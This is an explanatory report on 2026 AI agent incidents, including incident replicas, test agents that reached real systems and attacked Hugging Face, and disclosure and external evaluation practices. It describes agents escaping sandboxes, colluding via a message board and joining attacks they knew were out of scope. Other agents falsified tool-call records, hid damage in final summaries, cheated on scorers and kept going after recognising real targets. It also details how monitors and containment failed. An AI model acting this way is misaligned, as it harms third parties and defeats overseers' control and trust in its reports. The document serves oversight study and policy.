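Researchers can also test the suspected causes of catalogued incidents by recreating them. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 incidents as 108 replicas, nearly all with a matched control that lacks the suspected cause. In the Replit replica, an agent has to fix a bug during a freeze on code changes, and running the software's tests wipes the production database. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the production data in about half of the sessions where the tests used the production database and in none of the 15 control sessions, which supports the explanation in the public account of the incident.

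Across all the replicas, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls. The study's headline result is that 89% of the 108 replicas reproduced the harm, but only 57 (53%) did so with current models in the main runs. Another 23 needed older or weaker models, and 16 reproduced the harm only after changes such as giving the agent more turns or adding details of the product.

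The study never reproduced the Copilot weakness. One model recognized the hidden request as an attack and refused it. This doesn't disprove the original demonstration, since the replica may lack some feature of the real product, and the models may have improved. Claude Code and Codex asked for permission in the Replit replica and deleted nothing in six sessions, so rates from the study's own agent software may overstate the risk in commercial products.

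The researchers also used the replicas to compare safeguards. They added a note to each tool's output naming the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would delete the production database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then did harm in 1 of 40 sessions, on replicas where it had usually done harm before. Most of the harm still occurred when notes of the same length didn't mention the hazard. Such a warning could help the retailer, but someone would first have to notice that the databases were shared, and could then separate them instead.

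Requiring confirmation from a simulated user prevented all harm in 27 sessions per model. The simulated user approved only actions the task required, so it was a far better reviewer than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who approved 86% of dangerous commands. Requiring confirmation also made the agents less useful. GPT-5.6-luna finished its task in 26% of sessions with confirmation (7 of 27), compared with 40% without a safeguard (94 of 234).

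#### Details missing from the reports

The same catalogues are poor evidence about which safeguards work in real use. In 390 of the registry's 487 records, the source doesn't show whether a safeguard held, and no record in the registry establishes what access the agent's tools had.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that reporting based on public data leaves out sensitive but useful material, such as the agent's chain of thought and browser history. The agent's own summary is a poor substitute for these records. In the replicas, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the damage in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

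In August 2026, a coalition of more than 120 organizations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a framework that would require participating companies to disclose certain agent incidents and keep detailed records of them, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). These disclosures and records could give catalogues more near misses and better accounts of causes, but calculating a failure rate would also require the total number of tasks agents ran.

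## Agents under test that reached real systems in 2026

Several of the incidents that catalogues recorded in 2026 began as tests. AI developers and a British government institute set agents to attack practice targets, but the agents went on to attack real companies and people who had no part in the tests, and they took company data.

Containment, which means keeping an agent within the systems its operator has authorized it to use, failed in most of these cases. If the online retailer had run its coding agent on a machine with no route to the live database, the agent could not have deleted the customer table, even if the engineer had approved the command. Approval works only if someone judges an action correctly, and monitoring works only if someone reads the record in time. Containment needs neither, but it gives no protection once the agent has found a way out. Tests of hacking skill rely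 heavily on containment because developers switch off other safeguards to find out what a model can do.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI used the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, the agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, the company tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model it had trained to be highly persistent. The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they shared an internal server that supplied software packages.

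Agents used that server to exchange messages and, from 8 July, to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production workers (which process users' datasets), gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions in four and a half days. That is one every 22 seconds, so a person could hardly have approved each one.

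Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

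The share of agents that took part depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands. If the total was 20,000, 6% used the message board and 3.5% joined the attack, but most agents may never have found the board. Of the 533 that had been using it for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. The higher figure is more worrying because it measures what agents did once they had the opportunity. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as out of scope. They joined because they expected it to help them cheat on their tasks and because they were inclined to help other agents.

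### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and locked the agents out on 13 July. Three days later it announced the attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI began investigating on 19 July, after an alert that agents were gaining access to its own internal systems. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned from this exchange that its own agents were responsible. By then the attack had been over for a week. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its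 role on 21 July.

OpenAI had seen parts of the problem much earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic crashed the package server, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

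The alerts worked, at least in part, but nobody was required to stop a test when one went off. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI's monitor for agent misbehaviour was little help, because the company had used it mainly on its staff's coding agents. The 99.9% coverage that OpenAI reported in March did not include research tests like these.

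### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible. They had already worked out the data they needed to submit, but they held it back because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had not set up any such check.

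If OpenAI is right, keeping answers off the internet would remove much of the agents' incentive to attack real systems. But Wijk and colleagues' explanation implies that agents would still have a reason to attack any system that might reveal how they are scored. This second explanation fits the agents' written reasoning better, although Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI to read most of that reasoning.

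The accounts also differ on whether agents falsified their records. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool-call results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%), all of them small tests. OpenAI may have been describing different runs or different logs. The difference matters because a monitor that reads falsified records can miss what an agent did.

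The published figures on impossible tasks also differ. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, while the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. This may be because OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct answer however the agent obtained it, so agents may have cheated on some impossible tasks that were counted as solved.

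The outside investigation left large parts of the incident unexamined. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. Its scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's response and the company's planned fixes. The investigators could not run the research model. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts, and they warn that it made errors and may have described the agents too charitably.

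Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They acknowledge that wanting to encourage other companies to invite investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour.

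### Other tests that reached outsiders

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three organizations. All six took place in environments run by Irregular, a company that builds security tests. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, these environments were connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told Claude that they were not.

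The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of production data. Each time, it recognized that the system was real but continued. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, after concluding that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated cases and not a controlled comparison.

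Six of the 141,006 reviewed runs is about 1 in 23,500, but most of those runs may have taken place in environments without the fault. The rate could be far higher among runs with an open connection and an unreachable practice target.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, deliberately gave its agents internet access and disabled some safety filters, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs (8%), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the 19 recorded actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Ranking the models would require knowing how many runs each had, and one run could include several actions.

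Cyber Daily reports that AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and started investigating within an hour. AISI states in its technical paper, quoted by Willison, that the agents' attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm. AISI's 8% figure is unusually informative because it has a clear denominator. If the runs were independent, the true rate for this test would probably be between 5% and 14%.

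*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) also lists cases involving Google and Meta. Google's Gemini carried out three intrusions during an evaluation by Irregular and stopped each time once it identified the target as real. Meta's Muse Spark also reached a real system in an evaluation by Irregular, but it is unclear whether it stopped.

An OpenAI agent under evaluation reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June. OpenAI detected this 54 days later, on 11 August, and the disclosure came 44 days after that, on 24 September. Having to search months of old records could explain the slow detection, but not the delay between detection and disclosure.

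| Agents and targets | Event | Detection | Disclosure | First discoverer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July (Hugging Face); source identified 20 July (OpenAI) | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face |
| Claude models, three organizations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Agents tested by AISI, people and organizations | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August | AISI |
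| Gemini, real targets in an Irregular test | May | Not listed | August | Not listed |
| Muse Spark, a real system in an Irregular test | July | Not listed | August | Not listed |
| OpenAI agent, Australian statistics portal | 18 June | 11 August | 24 September | OpenAI |

All dates are in 2026. "Not listed" means that Bouke's table of incidents does not give the detail.

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have noticed an attack before the tester did. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected anything. Without Anthropic's review, these break-ins might never have appeared in any catalogue. The cluster of disclosures in July and August therefore partly reflects how hard developers were looking for break-ins.

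### An audit of 22 incidents

Bouke examined 22 incidents that developers, testers or public bodies had documented between January 2025 and 26 September 2026. Twelve happened during evaluations and six during internal tests. In three more, agents being trained or evaluated reached public services. Only one came from deployment, the deletion of a production database in July 2025, which matches the Replit case.

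These numbers do not show that agents are safer at work than in tests. Bouke included only incidents with a first-hand report from a developer, a tester or an official body, and companies that only use agents rarely publish one. Five of the 12 evaluation incidents took place in the environments of one contractor, Irregular, so a single weakness in its set-up could be counted several times. Two of the 22 incidents were staged experiments that had no effect outside a sandbox.

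| Question | Finding | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Did network access play a part? | Open access from a supposedly isolated environment | 19 |
| Did the agent stop? | It carried on | 13 |
| | The report doesn't say | 5 |
| | Other outcomes | 4 |
| Could the agent do the task within its limits? | No | 6 |
| | The report doesn't say | 9 |
| | Other answers | 7 |

The count of 19 is slightly too high for its description because it includes the AISI case, where internet access was part of the test. It also doesn't measure how often agents escape when a connection is open, because failed attempts rarely become public.

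The label "carried on or stopped" can leave out important details, as the four other outcomes show. Gemini stopped. Anthropic's research model also stopped, but only after it had broken in. In a staged test, a Claude model reported supposed wrongdoing to regulators and the media without authorization. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but a fault in the test software prevented it, and it tried seven more times. Someone who looked only at the result would have counted it as an agent that refused to stop.

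### Faulty tests or agents that ignore limits

One reading of these incidents is that testers made mistakes and the agents simply did what the test asked. The other is that agents don't respect limits when they have a task to finish. Bouke's model separates the two factors. For each attempt,

P(outside effect) = P(agent tries) × P(barrier lets it through | agent tries).

Suppose one laboratory's agents try to reach outside systems in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and nothing stops them. Another laboratory's agents try in 1 of every 10 runs, but its barrier blocks 99% of the attempts. Both have one incident per 1,000 runs. But if the second laboratory's barrier fails because of a configuration mistake, its incident rate rises a hundredfold. Readers can't tell these laboratories apart by incident counts alone. They would also need the number of blocked attempts, which the published reports don't give.

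Anthropic favours the first reading for its own cases, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. This is partly fair, because Claude was told to attack and that it had no internet access, and could reasonably have taken the first real system it met for part of the exercise. According to Bouke, a faulty prompt led AISI's agents to believe wrongly that their task had no solution. The legal news service Out-Law reports that AISI had not told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online.

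Impossible tasks also seem to make agents more likely to look for a way out. In OpenAI's test, the 198 never-solved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. From these figures, Bouke calculates that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

The ratio doesn't prove that impossibility was the cause, because agents also spend longer on hard tasks and so have more time to find the board. One of OpenAI's first warning signs came on 8 May, in a training run, when an agent working on a spreadsheet task could not open the online files it needed and tried to break through the package server to get them. Impossible tasks are also common outside laboratories. The retailer's coding agent could face one whenever a file is missing or a login has expired.

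Mistakes in the tests cannot explain why agents continued after recognizing that they had gone too far. Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack they knew was out of scope. Some agents have also exceeded their limits when the task was possible. Bouke includes here a case from OpenAI in which a model published its programming contest entry against instructions.

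OpenAI attributes part of the cause to training. Agents sometimes earned a reward after probing or exploiting the systems around them, which reinforced the behaviour. In one training run that helped produce the research model, such probing became more common as training went on. OpenAI still describes the July attack as the result of a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. But agents had already used the package server to reach the internet in May and had taken control of it in June.

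Misconfiguration and the agents' own behavior both contributed, to degrees that vary by case. Misconfiguration explains most of how Claude reached real systems, but much less of the Hugging Face attack, where agents exploited previously unknown flaws to get past a barrier. Differences between models also suggest that the agents' behavior mattered. Gemini, Anthropic's research model and Opus 4.7 were all tested in environments from the same contractor. The first two stopped after recognizing that a target was real, whereas Opus 4.7 carried on.

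### Pauses and new controls

OpenAI stopped its active ExploitGym tests on 20 July and then blocked the benchmark from running. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work involving the research model's family. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. It later temporarily halted some training and reorganized its teams, according to a machine-written summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). AISI ended the tests that had led to its incident.

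OpenAI has since put high-risk test code in separate virtual machines with two independent layers of network control, and prohibits such tests from reaching the internet even indirectly. It has also extended monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and evaluations, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, if responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, which the on-call staff chose not to do on 27 June.

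Some of the other changes were still plans in August. OpenAI was developing a tool to stop tests across the company, and had not yet defined which kinds of misbehaviour staff must escalate. Anthropic promised to monitor its tests continuously and to introduce stricter checks on contractors, and was discussing an outside review with METR that would include access to all transcripts.

The results OpenAI published with its August report are encouraging, but they come from replays and preliminary experiments. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had improved its detection methods with hindsight and was testing them on the same incident that prompted the improvement. An early alert also helps only if someone then stops the test.

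In another experiment, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products made agents less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym tests, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. This is good evidence that an agent's instructions and software affect its behaviour. Operators would still need the absolute rate to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because a hundredfold reduction would leave one case in every 1,000 runs if the original rate were 10%, but one in 100,000 if it were 0.1%.

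None of the events on Bouke's list with a stated month happened after July, but that is not evidence that the new controls work. The search ended on 26 September, and the Australian incident took 98 days to become public. An August incident with the same delay would not have appeared until November or December. To show an improvement, developers would have to publish how many runs they monitored and how many attempts to leave the test environment they blocked or missed, before and after the changes.

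## What developers disclose and what outsiders can audit

Most of the public record of the 2026 break-ins comes from the organizations whose agents were responsible. To check such accounts or learn how a developer runs its agents day to day, outsiders can read the developer's public documents, test its products, examine its internal records or work inside the company for weeks or months. The later options can reveal more but require more cooperation from the company.

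### Four levels of scrutiny

Public documents show what a company claims about its agents. The online retailer could learn from a vendor's manual whether its coding agent asks before deleting data and how to stop the agent, but not whether these features work.

To find that out, someone has to test the product. The retailer could give the agent a copy of its database and press "stop" halfway through a deletion. Any customer can run such a test, and the result doesn't depend on the vendor's honesty. But it doesn't show how the vendor monitors its own agents or how other customers use theirs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether a company's monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. Tests of finished products also come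 too late for incidents during development. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, which no customer could have tested.

Internal records include agents' logs, monitoring alerts and notes on how staff handled the alerts. An outsider could use them to calculate what share of activity a monitor reads or how long an alert went unanswered. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the agents they used internally and gave it access to their most capable models, including the raw chains of thought. But internal records omit whatever the company didn't log. When an agent deleted jobs on Anthropic's computing cluster, for example, no monitoring record existed to confirm what had gone wrong.

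Evaluators who work on site can watch what staff do when an alert comes in and ask why. They might learn, for example, that engineers often run agents in a set-up the monitor doesn't cover. On-site evaluators also depend on the company for desks, logins and sometimes fees, so the terms of their access matter.

### What public documents contain

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) records what the public could find out about 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025. The researchers chose them from 95 candidates suggested by AI search tools. Each agent had to be able to make at least three tool calls by itself, change things outside the conversation and handle several kinds of loosely specified tasks. It also had to be a public product that people without programming skills could set up, and it had to pass at least one test of importance, such as 10,000 online searches or a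 developer worth at least $1 billion.

The 30 agents are 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. The rules exclude specialized agents, such as one that only prepares insurance approvals, and agents that companies use only internally. Claude Code qualifies because people can use it for general tasks as well as coding.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, or 1,350 in total, using documentation, websites, demonstrations and papers. They didn't test the agents. Each researcher covered the same fields for every agent, and at least one colleague reviewed each entry. The team then gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes. Only 23% had replied by publication, and 4 of 30 gave substantive comments.

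| Subject | Finding | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety documents | Refer to a safety framework | 15 |
| | No safety framework found | 10 |
| | Have a system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Internal testing | No safety results disclosed | 25 |
| Third-party testing | Documented | 3 |
| | No information found | 23 |
| Usage monitoring | None, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
| Stopping the agent | Documented way to pause or stop it | 20 |
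| | No documented way, although it runs autonomously | 4 |

A system card is a developer's published report on a system's tests and risks. In its results, the paper counts four agents with their own system card, but in a case study it counts only two. Some of the other counts don't add up to 30 because the paper doesn't describe the remaining agents. In the paper, "usage monitoring" seems to mean what customers can see of their own agents' activity, rather than the monitoring that OpenAI and Anthropic use to catch misbehaviour.

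Developers were far less open about safety than about their products' features. Of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 (56%) had no public information, compared with 92 (about 8%) of the other 1,110 entries. Business platforms had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty. Many of these platforms leave safeguards to the customer, and seven of the 13 describe options for setting up safeguards but no way of isolating the agent.

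The results on stopping an agent are probably the most useful to an operator. The four autonomous agents without a documented way to stop them were Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, a customer's only options are to stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. If the retailer used such a platform, it might have to shut down customer service to stop one agent from deleting a table.

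#### Silence is not absence

These counts describe what developers publish, and their actual practices may be better. Staufer and colleagues therefore wrote "None found" where they saw no public information and "None" only where they confirmed that something was absent. Outsiders had tested at least three of the 30 agents, but that count leaves out any undisclosed tests.

A developer may be monitoring its agents even when it has published no results. OpenAI was already monitoring its staff's coding agents at the end of 2025, but it published its account of the results in March 2026.

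The low response rate could mean that companies had no good undisclosed tests, or that they had some and didn't report them. Companies had four weeks to mention such tests, so a company's silence is slight evidence that it had none. But the company may have ignored the email, or its lawyers may have advised against answering.

#### Why the two indexes don't make a trend

The 2024 AI Agent Index, an earlier edition, covered 67 systems under broader selection rules, including some built by academic research groups. The change in rules could by itself make developers look more or less open from one edition to the next.

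Suppose outsiders have tested 10 of the 30 best-known products and 1 of 37 smaller ones. An index of all 67 would report that 16% had been tested (11 of 67). If the next edition covered only the 30 best-known products, the share would rise to 33% without any new testing.

The questions also changed. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page lists only nine fields as unchanged from 2024, 16 as new and 16 as modified, which accounts for 41 of the 45 fields. In both editions, developers disclosed little about safety. Measuring a change in disclosure would require applying the 2025 rules and questions to another year's agents.

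### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged the same. The arrangements that followed differ considerably.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Its six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to those redactions.

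METR doesn't have access to customer data, which limits what it can learn about agents in ordinary use. It can study how Anthropic's staff run Claude, but it wouldn't see, for example, a session in which a customer's agent deleted the wrong table. It could still learn something about customers' agents if Anthropic shared aggregate figures.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares hosting independent evaluators to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. One big difference is that a bank examiner acts for a public authority, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

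Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, directly for the work and also runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large enough not to depend on the fee, but a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

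OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward, and has a preliminary agreement to test its monitors. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but also publish some findings. The terms for Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, are more detailed:

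| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, except customer data, privileged material and model design | Findings without a veto, subject to defined redactions | At work since October |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, subject to redactions of confidential information | Four-month pilot, announced in November |
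| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and records of past runs | A report on released models only, subject to redactions | Six-week pilot, due to start in early December |

Apollo Research's work comes closest to an audit of how agents are run. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out to examine, among other things, whether models subvert their controls during OpenAI's internal use. OpenAI says they have not, which is a specific claim that Apollo can confirm or refute. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building assessments around such claims.

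Apollo can publish what it hears from OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's explanation quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

#### Is this employee-like access?

OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it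 won't be enough* (2026), that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors and can choose which staff they speak to. (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI.) It is reasonable for a company to screen assessors for security risks and conflicts of interest, but if it also chooses the interviewees, it can keep assessors away from the people who know where the monitoring fails.

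Employees may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, the dismissals could discourage the frank conversations that make it worthwhile for evaluators to work on site.

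#### A published assessment with most of the evidence removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, studied how much AI speeds up the company's research, not how the company supervises agents. The work began before the September pledge and drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with staff. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

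METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outside review can also lead to corrections. After reviewing an earlier risk report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

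Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR's funding makes that reliance somewhat easier to accept. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

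### The White House accord and state laws

On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on the control of advanced AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company is expected to monitor its models, prevent them from gaining unintended access to other systems, and have an internal team check that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then examines the same controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

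The public may therefore never see the results. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards together. One signatory could hire an evaluator for a year, another could commission a review of its policy documents, and both could claim to have complied.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it would benefit from stricter rules on who may do them, but the question is fair. By December, the accord's most visible result was OpenAI's programme. The company says the programme's assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

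State governments can go further by making audits compulsory. California's plans include a registry of AI auditors, which could help companies and the public find qualified ones, but a registry doesn't by itself give auditors access to records. Illinois requires annual audits from 2028, so its law had produced no evidence about agents by December 2026. How much evidence the audits produce will depend on whether auditors examine logs and alerts or only written policies, and on how much of their reports becomes public.

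Lawsuits can also give outsiders access to internal records. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the case proceeds, OpenAI may have to hand over documents that no evaluator has seen, though only those relevant to the dispute.

### The case for compulsory reporting

Audits examine one company at a time. To compare companies, outsiders need the same few figures from each, such as how many sessions its agents ran, what share of those sessions its monitors read, and how many serious incidents it found. Staufer and colleagues suggest that voluntary reporting is not enough and that structured requirements may be needed.

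Suppose two companies' agents each run 10 million sessions. One company's monitor reads all of them and finds 50 serious incidents, while the other's reads a random 10% and finds 20. The first company appears worse, but if both monitors are equally good at recognizing misbehaviour, the comparison should use

incidents found / (sessions × share monitored).

This gives 5 incidents per million sessions for the first company and 20 for the second. A customer who did not know what share of sessions each company monitored would choose the wrong supplier.

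A duty to report only incidents could make monitoring worse, because a company that monitors less carefully finds fewer incidents to report. Companies therefore also need to report the share of sessions they monitor, and auditors should check a sample of sessions for what the monitor missed.

Confidentiality is a weaker objection here than it was to METR's report. Competitors could not learn how to build a better model from a count of incidents. The number of sessions could reveal how well a product is selling, but a company could give the total to a regulator or an auditor and publish only the rate. Developers also already have many of these figures. OpenAI has published the coverage of its internal monitor, and Anthropic has published the sampling rates for several kinds of traffic.

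Security is a better reason to withhold some details. Anyone planning to misuse an agent would benefit from a list of the systems that nobody monitors. A developer could publish the share of systems that are unmonitored and give the list only to the auditor.

The most serious practical problem is the lack of an agreed definition of an incident. Company surveys already count different things as incidents, and a law that required companies to report "all agent incidents" would produce official statistics with the same inconsistency. Regulators could start with events that are easier to define, such as unauthorized access to another organization's systems or the loss of production data, and add near misses later.

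Even a short report would burden small operators. The retailer has one coding agent and no compliance department. Its vendor already counts the sessions but often can't tell an accidental deletion from an intended one. Staufer and colleagues describe the same problem with HubSpot's agents, where neither the platform nor the business using it can fully see the other's part. A workable rule might require vendors to report agent usage and large operators to report serious harm, while letting small businesses report accidents to their vendor through a short form.
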